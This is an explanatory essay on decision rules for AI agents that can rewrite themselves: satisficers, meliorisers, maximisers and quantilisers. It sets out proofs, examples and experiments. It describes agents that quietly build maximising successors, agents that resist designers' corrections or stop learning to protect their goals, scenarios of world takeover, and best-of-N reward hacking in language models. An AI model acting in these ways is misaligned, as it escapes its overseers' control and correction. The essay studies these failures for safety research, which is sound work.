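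A rising score alone would not establish this, because a search that never changes its method can also find better agents if it runs for longer. The Hyperagents experiments include a more direct measure. According to *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), the researchers hold the improving agent fixed, let it produce new agents, choose the best by one set of tests and score it on another. This separates skill at a task from skill at producing better successors. In the main experiments, though, the tasks and the outer process that selects and evaluates agents stayed the same. The Darwin machine's agents could not change their selection process either, so both systems test selection rules that people chose.

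Other direct comparisons give mixed results. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviews experiments that start two improvers from the same point. In one of these, AIDE², the experimenters compared an agent discovered by search with one engineered by people, running each three times. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the experimenters called the result inconclusive.

Another experiment in the same review comes close to isolating the effect of the source of suggestions. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) uses a language model to improve a program that improves other programs. The rewritten improver did better than the original when GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, but not when GPT-3.5 or Mixtral did.

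## Which rules an agent would keep when it can rewrite itself

The agents in most of these experiments could not change the rule that selected their successors, but an agent with access to its whole program could. An agent that satisfices, meliorises or maximises can approve a successor that follows the same rule, at least under favourable assumptions. It is much harder to show that the agent would approve only such successors.

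### Satisficers that build maximisers

A satisficer can approve any successor that reaches its threshold, whatever rule the successor follows. If the van's program has a threshold of 50 and expects a maximising version of itself to average 58, it may build the maximiser. Yudkowsky therefore concludes on Arbital that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, made a stronger claim. He argued that for any utility function U,

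E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists],

because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes takes another. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the work to the new program. If the agent finds rewriting easy, becoming a maximiser is the easier way to reach the threshold.

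Armstrong's example is an agent that wants an expected total of nine paperclips, so it would stop once it was 90 per cent sure of having made ten. A maximiser would go on making paperclips or, if its utility function had an upper limit, go on counting the ones it had. Armstrong concluded that builders should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless they have very carefully ruled out every version of this move.

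The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is often acceptable to a satisficer. But a satisficer has no preference among acceptable options, so whether it makes the change depends on how early in its search it considers rewriting itself.

### Objections to Armstrong's argument

One reader objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. Armstrong replied that an agent satisfied with staying as it is would never get anything done, so the case that matters is an agent still below its threshold. But such an agent could apparently take a maximiser's actions without rewriting itself.

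A reader called BruceyB described a case in which this fails. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. She would accept the nine, so before the toss the game is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would hold out for ten, which makes the game worth 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by changing how she will choose later.

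She doesn't have to become a maximiser, though. A satisficer with a threshold of ten would also refuse the nine, and the game would be worth 9 to that successor too. The example shows that a satisficer may need to change its threshold, which is a smaller change than giving up satisficing.

Another reader pointed out that Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy before the toss and then followed it. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would behave like a maximiser. That holds in Sally's game, where only one strategy reaches the threshold, but if several do, the agent can settle for any of them.

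Some readers thought the argument depended on a poor definition. They would put the limit inside the utility function, so that an agent gets credit for each of the first nine paperclips and none after that. Such an agent gains nothing by becoming an unlimited paperclip maximiser. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and that the disagreement was about words.

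The two definitions lead to different behaviour. Suppose a gamble offers a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, an expected total of ten. Armstrong's satisficer can accept it. The agent whose utility function is capped at nine paperclips values the gamble at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather have nine paperclips for certain. But it would also work to raise its chance of having nine from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, so the cap does not produce an agent that makes only a modest effort.

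The effort that maximising takes is a better objection when the agent has limited resources. In the earlier search example, the best threshold gave a net gain of 0.90 and examining all 100 options gave 0.49, so a satisficer that requires a net gain of 0.8 would refuse a successor that examined everything. Armstrong's inequality assumes a maximiser that finds the best action without using any resources, which a limited agent cannot build.

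This objection rules out only wasteful successors. The same satisficer could approve a successor with a threshold of 0.95, which gives a net gain of 0.875, although it looks at twice as many options as the best threshold requires. One reader also suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and could fail. This is a reason for restraint only while its opponents are strong enough to stop it.

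Builders might strengthen the rule by requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold again. Armstrong replied that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its estimate could not fall without new information. A ban on self-rewriting would not help, because a satisficer could still build a separate maximiser to gather resources. Another reader noted that this helper might carry on after the satisficer had enough.

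### Leaving meliorising behind

A melioriser can approve another melioriser that starts from the same plan and has a better way of finding improvements, so Arbital counts meliorising as reflectively consistent. But Arbital does not count it as reflectively stable, because a maximiser or another kind of agent might have a higher expected utility than a melioriser.

The earlier melioriser, with five programs in a row, got stuck at the one worth 5, although another was worth 9. Suppose someone suggests a successor that examines all five programs and runs the best. The successor is worth 9, minus a little for the examination, so the agent accepts it and stops being a melioriser.

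A melioriser gives up its rule only when it finds another that it expects to work better on its own machine. It would refuse a successor that tried to examine all 2³⁰⁰ ways of dividing the van's parcels, because that successor would never make a delivery. Meliorising is safer than satisficing, which lets an agent accept a successor it rates lower than its present program.

### Maximising without mistakes

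An agent that maximises perfectly seems to have the best reason to keep its rule, since no other rule can score higher. Everitt and colleagues prove a result of this kind. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and a policy for the next step. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

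They consider three ways in which the agent might value a rewrite:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best policy is to install a function that always returns 1.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will stay in charge. Rewrites make no difference to its calculation, so it may damage itself by accident.
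- A realistic agent scores the future by its present utility function and recognises that the new policy will choose its later actions.

For the realistic agent, the value of taking action *a* and adopting policy π′ is

Q(*a*, π′) = E[ *u* + γ × V(π′) ],

where *u* is the utility of the next step and V(π′) is the value of everything that follows once π′ takes over, both judged by the present utility function.

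If the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts will do equally well. Suppose the agent adopted a policy that did worse after some observation it might receive. Keeping the first policy would have been better after that observation and no worse after any other, so the rewrite would have lowered expected utility, and an optimal agent would not have made it. The same argument applies at each later step.

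This protects the agent's results but not necessarily its rule. The successor might look up the right action for each situation in a table, without maximising anything. A later policy may also act badly in situations that the agent's own choices will never lead to. So, strictly, the theorem does not show that maximising is reflectively stable, though it may be enough for a builder who cares only about what the agent does.

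Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a good one, so it will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

### Maximising with small mistakes

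A limited agent can only approximate maximising. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model but let the agent's initial choice fall short of the best one by up to ε in expected utility. They then ask how much of the utility still attainable at step *t* the agent might lose from that step onwards. The worst case is close to

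min( ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

The first term follows from the discounting, because a loss of δ from step *t* onwards counts as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ at the start. The agent can accept the loss as long as that product is no more than ε. The second term is the most that any agent can lose.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent's margin of error ε is 0.01. A series of rewrites gives perfect results for 66 steps and nothing afterwards. Discounted to the start, the loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the margin of error even though the agent loses everything it could still have gained from step 67. With heavier discounting this can happen sooner, from step 9 if γ is 0.5 and ε is the same.

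A rewrite can also be disastrous, but only in an unlikely case. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an observation after which the new policy would lose 9 units. The average loss is 0.009 units, so the agent may again accept the rewrite.

Tětek and colleagues compare this imperfection with others that do not get worse over time. The table gives the upper limits on the loss for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, where an agent can get at most 10.

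| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

An agent that has the wrong utility function, has the wrong probabilities or discounts too heavily still maximises perfectly by its own standard, so it never adopts a policy that it considers worse. But the agent that discounts too heavily may lose a great deal from the start. Suppose the right discount factor γ is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9. It prefers full utility for seven steps and nothing afterwards to nothing for seven steps and full utility from then on. Measured with the right γ, that choice loses about 86 of a possible 100.

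How much the growing loss matters depends on the reason for discounting. If the builders care as little about later steps as the discounting implies, the whole loss is worth at most ε to them. Tětek and colleagues are more concerned about builders who care about step 67 as much as step 1, and who discount only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. The model lets the agent make any rewrite at any time and gives people no way to correct it. They suspect that more realistic models of error would show similar growth, but they have not proved it. Still, the result shows that the guarantee for perfect maximisers does not extend to agents with the imperfection a resource-limited agent is most certain to have.

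### Trusting one's own later choices

Even an agent that makes no mistakes may want to rewrite itself if someone else can predict its choices. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that recalculates at that point will refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to replace itself with a program that pays. Everitt's model leaves out cases like this because its world responds to the agent's actions and not to its program.

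Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for an agent to rewrite itself. An agent that follows the theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Demski and colleagues study two versions of it.

In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If the world rewards only outward behaviour, and not how the agent thinks, then for every policy that involves a rewrite, another takes the same outward actions without one and does equally well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has settled all its later choices in advance and does not have to trust them. The Vingean principle requires an agent to manage without knowing its later choices in advance.

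In the other version, the agent chooses an action for one observation at a time, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on two occasions and cannot remember the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other press is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. The agent would gain by rewriting itself to choose both presses together.

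Demski and colleagues show that the second version also never strictly prefers a rewrite, under five assumptions:

- Each rewrite changes only one other choice and cannot force a further rewrite.
- The result is the same whether the agent makes that choice through a rewrite or without one.
- The agent expects no coordination failures like the one with the buttons.
- It knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, though not which actions they will be.
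- It values a later choice that it knows only as "the best one" at least as highly as if it already knew which action that was.

They consider the last assumption very strong. It is like a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before finding it. A limited agent is unlikely to know this, because its later search may stop before it reaches the best option.

The conclusion is also weaker than reflective stability, because an agent that does not strictly prefer any rewrite may still accept one it considers equally good. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and think a realistic theorem would have to deal directly with an agent's uncertainty about its own calculations.

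### Löb's theorem and the Gödel machine

An agent that relies on proof has a different problem with trust. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a proof that

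EU(suggested action) ≥ EU(fallback).

Anyone who believes the agent's axioms can see that the agent will do at least as well as its fallback. To use the same argument to approve a successor built in the same way, with a fallback at least as good as its own, the agent would have to prove that if the successor proves an action is at least as good as its fallback, then it is. By Löb's theorem, an agent that shares the successor's axioms could prove this for every action only if it could already prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, meaning that the fallback is the worst possible choice.

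A Gödel machine is nearly the same kind of agent, except that its fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber allows it to rewrite its proof searcher, which should be one of the most valuable improvements. A new searcher that tries proof techniques in a slightly better order will find different proofs and so make different rewrites later. Löb's theorem prevents the machine from using the obvious reason to expect those rewrites to be good, which is that the new searcher will have proved them good. Fallenstein and Soares note that the machine could still approve successors with weaker axioms, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.

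A defender of the Gödel machine can reply that the machine doesn't need to show that its successor's theorems are true. The target theorem compares two whole programs that rely on the same axioms, so faulty axioms would affect both. When a rewrite changes very little, the machine might match the two programs' futures step by step and prove that the new program is better.

This reply avoids some of the difficulty, but the machine cannot prove that its axioms are free of contradiction. Contradictory axioms can prove anything, so a faster searcher might reach a disastrous rewrite sooner. Fallenstein and Soares add that the old program might happen to use the contradiction to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible program. As long as the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that the candidate is strictly better than continuing with the old program.

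The lever example from Schmidhuber's paper seems to avoid the problem. If pressing the lever is the best action at every moment, even the best possible later rewrite will have missed the rewards from pressing it now. The machine can then prove that it should start pressing without relying on any future proof. So Löb's theorem does not rule out all self-rewriting by a Gödel machine, but it does remove the natural justification for improving the proof searcher, on which the hope of repeated self-improvement mostly depends.

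### The procrastination paradox

Adding an axiom that whatever a later version of the agent proves is true makes the agent's axioms contradictory if the later version uses the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares show what can go wrong with an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when.

The agent can press the button now or wait. If it waits, it will be in the same position at the next step, with the same program. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed eventually. In both cases the goal is achieved, so waiting does no harm. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

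An agent that uses the standard axioms of set theory cannot complete this argument, because it cannot show that what its later self proves is true. If its fallback is to press the button, it does so. Fallenstein and Soares therefore think the obstacle also protects the agent, and that any way around it must not bring the paradox back.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically avoid the Löbian obstacle. Demski and colleagues work with probabilities partly because Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to avoid the obstacle suffers from almost the same paradox.

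They describe two partial solutions for agents that use proofs. One is to start with standard set theory, add an axiom that its theorems are true, add another that the theorems of the enlarged system are true, and so on. An agent that starts seven levels up can trust a successor on the sixth level, which can trust one on the fifth. After seven rewrites, the agent is back to standard set theory and cannot approve any more rewrites this way.

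The other solution lets an agent approve an unlimited number of rewrites. It uses an infinite sequence of systems, each of which can trust the next, but only about statements of a restricted form, such as "for every number of steps *n*, the AI has not destroyed the world by step *n*", which a computer could check for any particular *n*. Discounting lets the agent put comparisons of expected utility in this form, because the agent can calculate the value of the first steps and put an upper limit on the rest. With γ = 0.9, for example, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003. This result is more promising, but Fallenstein and Soares could not extend their methods to the Gödel machine, and they consider a fully satisfactory solution an open problem.

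### When a correct proof misleads

Even if a parent could trust every proof its successor finds, it might still be wrong to trust the successor's choices. Suppose an action pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. A successor that hasn't seen the coin can prove that the action is worth more than $20, since its expected value is

0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30.

Suppose the successor considers only actions that something else suggests to it, and that this action is suggested only when the coin has landed tails. The successor will then get $10 every time it takes the action, although its proof contains no mistake.

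A parent with a threshold of $20 would be wrong to conclude that a successor is good enough because it acts only on correct proofs of more than $20. The proof gives the action's average value over both results of the toss, but the successor takes the action after only one of them. The earlier argument for approving a satisficing successor avoids this mistake only if the successor judges each action in the situation it is actually in, including the fact that the action was suggested.

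The successor can correct its estimate if it knows how suggestions arise. Suppose the action always comes up after tails and comes up with probability *q* after heads. Once the successor receives the suggestion, the chance of heads is *q*/(1 + *q*), and the action's expected value in dollars is

(50*q* + 10)/(1 + *q*).

This is more than 20 only if *q* is more than one third. A maximiser that examined every action regardless of the coin would not need to know *q*, because considering this action would give it no information about the coin. A limited agent has to rely on some process to pick out a few options, so it needs to know what that process responds to before it can take even a correct proof at face value.

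## Target bands and quantilisers

No rule examined so far both suits a limited agent and stops it from handing its decisions to a maximiser. Several researchers have proposed replacements, most of which either put a second limit on the agent or make it choose partly at random.

### The request for a better rule

Arbital's "other-izer", a decision rule that has yet to be found, should suit a bounded agent, be acceptable in an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and preferably be reflectively stable. Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that any setting for how hard the agent tries should also survive when the agent rewrites itself.

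Its example is a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops. An agent whose utility function is capped at one pink car might keep painting to make success slightly more certain, like the earlier agent capped at nine paperclips.

Telling the agent to minimise its side effects would not make it mild either, because it might optimise the builders' measure of side effects hard enough to find any flaw in that measure. Yudkowsky would prefer an agent that gets its side effects fairly low and then stops trying to reduce them.

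The main difficulty is defining mildness so that it covers delegation. Building a second AI that optimises hard may take little effort, but it should not count as a mild solution, whereas building an equally mild AI could. A ban on building anything that steers the world would go too far, since it would rule out even a thermostat, which forces one part of the world to a particular temperature.

### A threshold with an upper limit

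In 2017 Armstrong suggested giving a satisficer an upper bound as well as a lower one. Suppose an agent accepts only actions with an expected total between 9 and 10 paperclips. A maximiser that would make a million overshoots this band, so the agent cannot approve it as a successor. The agent can approve a successor that uses the same band, just as a satisficer can approve one with the same threshold.

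A limited agent could use this rule because, as with an ordinary threshold, it can accept one option without examining the others. However, it has to show that the option's value is not too high, as well as not too low.

But the upper bound applies to the expected total, so even a very extreme plan can satisfy it if the agent is unlikely to carry it out. The agent could build the maximiser with a switch that turns it on with a probability of 9.5 in a million, and otherwise do nothing. The expected total would be 9.5 paperclips, which is within the band. The agent would almost always make no paperclips, but about once in 105,000 cases it would release the maximiser.

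Builders could exclude this lottery by requiring a 95 per cent chance that the actual number is 9 or 10. The agent might then build a successor that maximises the chance of making 9 or 10 paperclips. That successor would pass the test, but it might go to enormous lengths to count the paperclips. A maximiser can also fall within the band because it is inefficient. If the van's program accepts expected utilities between 50 and 57, it must refuse a perfect maximiser, which would average 58, but it can build one that wastes two minutes a trip and averages 56. The rule is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

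Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) had tried to deal with delegation more directly. He wanted a satisficer that would give little help to a maximiser of its utility function *u* and little resistance to an agent trying to minimise *u*. In his design, one AI builds the satisficer, aiming to raise *u* and lower a second utility function *v*. Another AI, which mainly aims to raise *v*, can veto the result. The first AI will not build a satisficer that raises *v* much, and the second will reject one that lowers it. Since the first AI does not know what *v* is, it has to build a satisficer that changes almost nothing except *u*.

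Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the design might still let a powerful agent with a randomly chosen goal take over the world. With suitable probabilities, the expected value of almost every possible *v* would stay the same, but the winning agent would probably not share human values. As in the paperclip lottery, the safeguard limits only averages. The design also needs two maximisers to produce one satisficer, so it is of little use to a limited agent.

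### Aiming at an expected total

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent a set of acceptable totals instead of a utility function. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent has to make the expected numbers of apples, oranges and euros spent fall within that set.

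The simplest case has one quantity and one target. Suppose the van's program should deliver an expected total of 55 parcels over two days, and it begins with a long round that delivers 40. The van is then equally likely to be in good order, in which case it can deliver up to 60 more on the second day, or to need a repair, in which case it can deliver up to 30. After the long round, the program can bring the expected total to anything between 40 and

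40 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 85.

The target of 55 is a third of the way up this range. To carry the target forward, the program aims a third of the way up whichever range it meets next. On the second day it aims for 20 parcels if the van is in good order and 10 if it is not. These average 15, which makes 55 with the 40 already delivered. If the only options on the second day are a full round and staying at the depot, the program takes the full round with probability one third.

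The same argument works over many steps. If every later target is a third of the way up its own range, their average is a third of the way up the average range, so the expected total stays on target. Dima and colleagues prove that their method meets any reachable target in expectation if the agent's model of the world is correct and finite and never returns to an earlier state. If the target is a range, the agent shifts it at each step and shrinks it where necessary to fit what is still reachable.

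The van delivers 40 parcels with a probability of two thirds, and 70 or 100 with a probability of one sixth each, so it averages 55 but never delivers exactly that number. Many plans can have the same average, so the agent can often pick one whose results vary less. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom for safety too, for instance by favouring actions that people usually take, or by avoiding situations from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They recommend using any such measure to weight a random choice rather than minimising it outright.

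Whether a limited agent can use the method depends on how it finds the ranges. To find the range for one quantity, Dima and colleagues use the plans with the highest and lowest expected totals, so the agent must first solve the same problem as a maximiser. The agent works backwards from the final states, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of combinations of state, action and next state. This is manageable in a small model, but decisions about 300 parcels can lead to 2³⁰⁰ states.

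Their proof requires less than this. Any two reference plans will generally work if one has an expected total below the target and the other has one above it. The van's program might use "stay at the depot on both days" and "drive a full round on both days". It would still have to estimate what each plan would yield from every situation it reached, but that is usually much easier than finding the best plan.

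An unreachable target causes a different problem. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it has to learn. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

(share of past trials) × (average reward so far − threshold).

Suppose an agent has chosen A in 80 per cent of trials, for an average reward of 0.5, and B in 20 per cent, for an average of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.45, A scores 0.04 and B scores −0.01, so the agent stays with A. With a threshold of 0.6, A scores −0.08 and B scores −0.04, so the agent tries B again although B has done worse. This is useful while a better action might exist, but if no action can reach the threshold, the agent never settles on one action.

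An agent that aims at a target total could still build a maximiser. If the van's program could switch on a maximiser that would deliver 1,000 parcels, it could meet a target of 55 by switching it on with a small probability, unless its safety measures made that choice unlikely. The method improves on satisficing in one respect. An agent whose acceptable range extends to the highest reachable total starts out as a satisficer, but as the range shrinks, its upper end can fall below that total. The agent then avoids maximising in some situations where an ordinary satisficer might maximise.

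### Quantilisers

Taylor's own proposal, the quantiliser (published in 2016), starts with a base distribution, a set of probabilities for the possible actions that the builders already trust. These might reflect how often people take each action in a similar situation. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the best fraction *q*, weighted by the base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

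If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards 0, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action in that distribution. Builders can therefore use *q* to adjust how strongly the agent optimises, which Arbital describes as desirable.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the step behind Taylor's main guarantee. Let D(*a*) be the base probability of action *a* and Q(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The actions in the best fraction have a combined base probability of *q*, so the agent divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make the total 1. Every other action gets 0, and an action on the boundary may get less than its full share. So Q(*a*) is never more than D(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that action *a* does, and is never negative, then

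Σₐ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σₐ D(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance for a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is among the best 1 per cent. The bound holds even if the utility function does not account for the disaster.

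A maximiser has no comparable protection, because it puts all its probability on one action. Suppose the base distribution gives each of 100 routes a 1 per cent chance, and the average hidden harm is 1 unit. If all the harm comes from one route, that route does 100 units. A maximiser might choose it every time, while a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 would choose it at most one time in ten and do at most 10 units of harm on average.

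An agent that takes some action *t* times as often as it would under the base distribution could cause *t* times the expected harm, since all the harm might come from that action. Taylor proved that, among rules that never raise any action's probability by more than a factor of *t*, the quantiliser with *q* = 1/*t* has the highest expected utility.

### Choosing *q*

Suppose the expected utilities of actions in the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the average hidden harm is again 1. The best fraction *q* of actions then has an average expected utility of 100 − 50*q* and an average hidden harm of at most 1/*q*.

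| *q* | Average expected utility | Most hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.05 | 97.5 | 20 | 77.5 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

The guaranteed value is highest at about *q* = 0.14. Reducing *q* from there to 0.01 raises the average expected utility by only 6.5 but lowers the guaranteed value by about 86.

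Builders who saw only the expected utilities would be tempted to keep reducing *q*. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this objection and compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance while it adds risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. It also asks how builders could estimate the hidden harm. In this example, if the average harm were 50 or more, plain imitation would have the best guarantee.

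### Sampling instead of ranking

Ranking every action would take a limited agent as much work as maximising. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a shortcut in which the agent draws *N* actions from the base distribution and takes the best one. The agent can take only an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given action at least once is at most *N* times its base probability, so the bound still holds with *N* in place of 1/*q*.

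With *N* = 100, the van's program would score only 100 of the 2³⁰⁰ loading plans, and a risk of one in a million would again rise to at most one in 10,000. On average, the best of 100 draws is better than about 99 per cent of the base distribution, compared with 99.5 per cent for an exact quantiliser with *q* = 0.01. A limited agent can therefore closely approximate Taylor's rule if it can draw from the base distribution and score what it draws. But training a system to act as a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

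### Where the bound stops helping

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. This works if most of the heap is sound, but builders need some reason to believe that it is. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) considers a quantiliser with a uniform base distribution over outcomes. This distribution does not reflect what people consider normal, so if most high-scoring outcomes involve seizing resources, a random draw from the best 1 per cent probably will too.

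The bound also assumes that hidden effects are mostly harmful. Suppose two actions are equally common in the base distribution, and one has a hidden benefit of 1,000 units while the other has a hidden harm of 1,000 units. Their average hidden effect is zero. If only the harmful action is in the best fraction, the quantiliser can choose it but can't choose the action that would offset it. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but gains are not, either imitation or maximising has the best guarantee.

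The protection weakens further if the agent quantilises each step separately, because the factor 1/*q* applies every time. A sequence of *n* actions can then become (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. With *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence of six actions that people would follow once in a million cases could become certain.

An agent can avoid this multiplication by drawing whole plans, but the best of 100 human plans may be little better than what a good human would do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a more efficient method for problems with a limited number of states. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty at each step, and its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method helps in small models, but not when the number of states is astronomical.

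Yudkowsky worries instead that, in the long run, a quantiliser will tend to choose plans that fall short of very good outcomes if those outcomes are unlikely under the base distribution.

### Whether a quantiliser would build a maximiser

MIRI argues that quantilisers can avoid the satisficer's problem with successors, because building a maximiser can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilise. If people in the agent's position would build a maximiser only once in a million cases, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would build one at most once in 10,000. Arbital describes this as the key idea. But quantilising only makes building a maximiser unlikely, and it offers little protection if the base distribution describes AI developers who build powerful optimisers for a living.

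The bound also applies to every other kind of successor, so if people rarely build quantilisers, the agent will rarely build one either. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Taylor's rule therefore survives mainly because the agent seldom rewrites itself, which is a weak defence for an agent meant to improve itself repeatedly.

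Even a successor that quantilises can loosen the guarantee. If the parent draws its successor from the best 1 per cent of possible programs, and the successor draws its action from the best 1 per cent of possible actions, the risk can grow by a factor of 100 × 100 = 10,000.

### Tests of quantilisers in games

Carey tested quantilisers on three games in which the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot was meant to move forward without falling but was rewarded for leaning forward. In another, a car between two hills was meant to reach the finish as quickly as possible but was rewarded for moving right. In the third, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey approximated the base distribution with recordings of people playing (380 for pinball and 3,835 for the hopping robot).

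The agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three games and did worse than the quantilisers by the true measure. The quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilising would help most. The systems also learned only approximations of the rule from a limited number of recordings. These results are decent evidence that quantilising is safer than maximising a faulty reward, but only weak evidence that it is worth using instead of imitation.

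### Choosing a language model's output

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's separate minimums to language models. Its method, SITAlign, builds an answer piece by piece to maximise one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds.

To test whether a threshold could be enough, the researchers had a language model write 20 answers to each test prompt and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. The harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. With such a threshold, SITAlign's answers won or tied on helpfulness more often than those of an earlier method that combined the goals with weights, by a margin of 22.3 per cent.

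SITAlign satisfices only the secondary goals and still maximises the main one. The 90 per cent figure comes from answers that nobody selected for helpfulness. Among the answers that pass the threshold, the most helpful might come disproportionately from the harmful tenth, for example when a user asks for dangerous instructions.

Developers also use best-of-*N* sampling, which closely resembles the sampled quantiliser. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, a language model writes *N* answers and the system returns the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. The language model's usual output serves as the base distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance commonly rises and then falls as *N* grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include answers that the scoring model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large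 Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. The guaranteed value in the table above rises and falls in much the same way, although it describes only the worst case.

A softer version is more likely to choose high-scoring candidates but doesn't always take the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. Some softer settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very soft one lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the protection modest.

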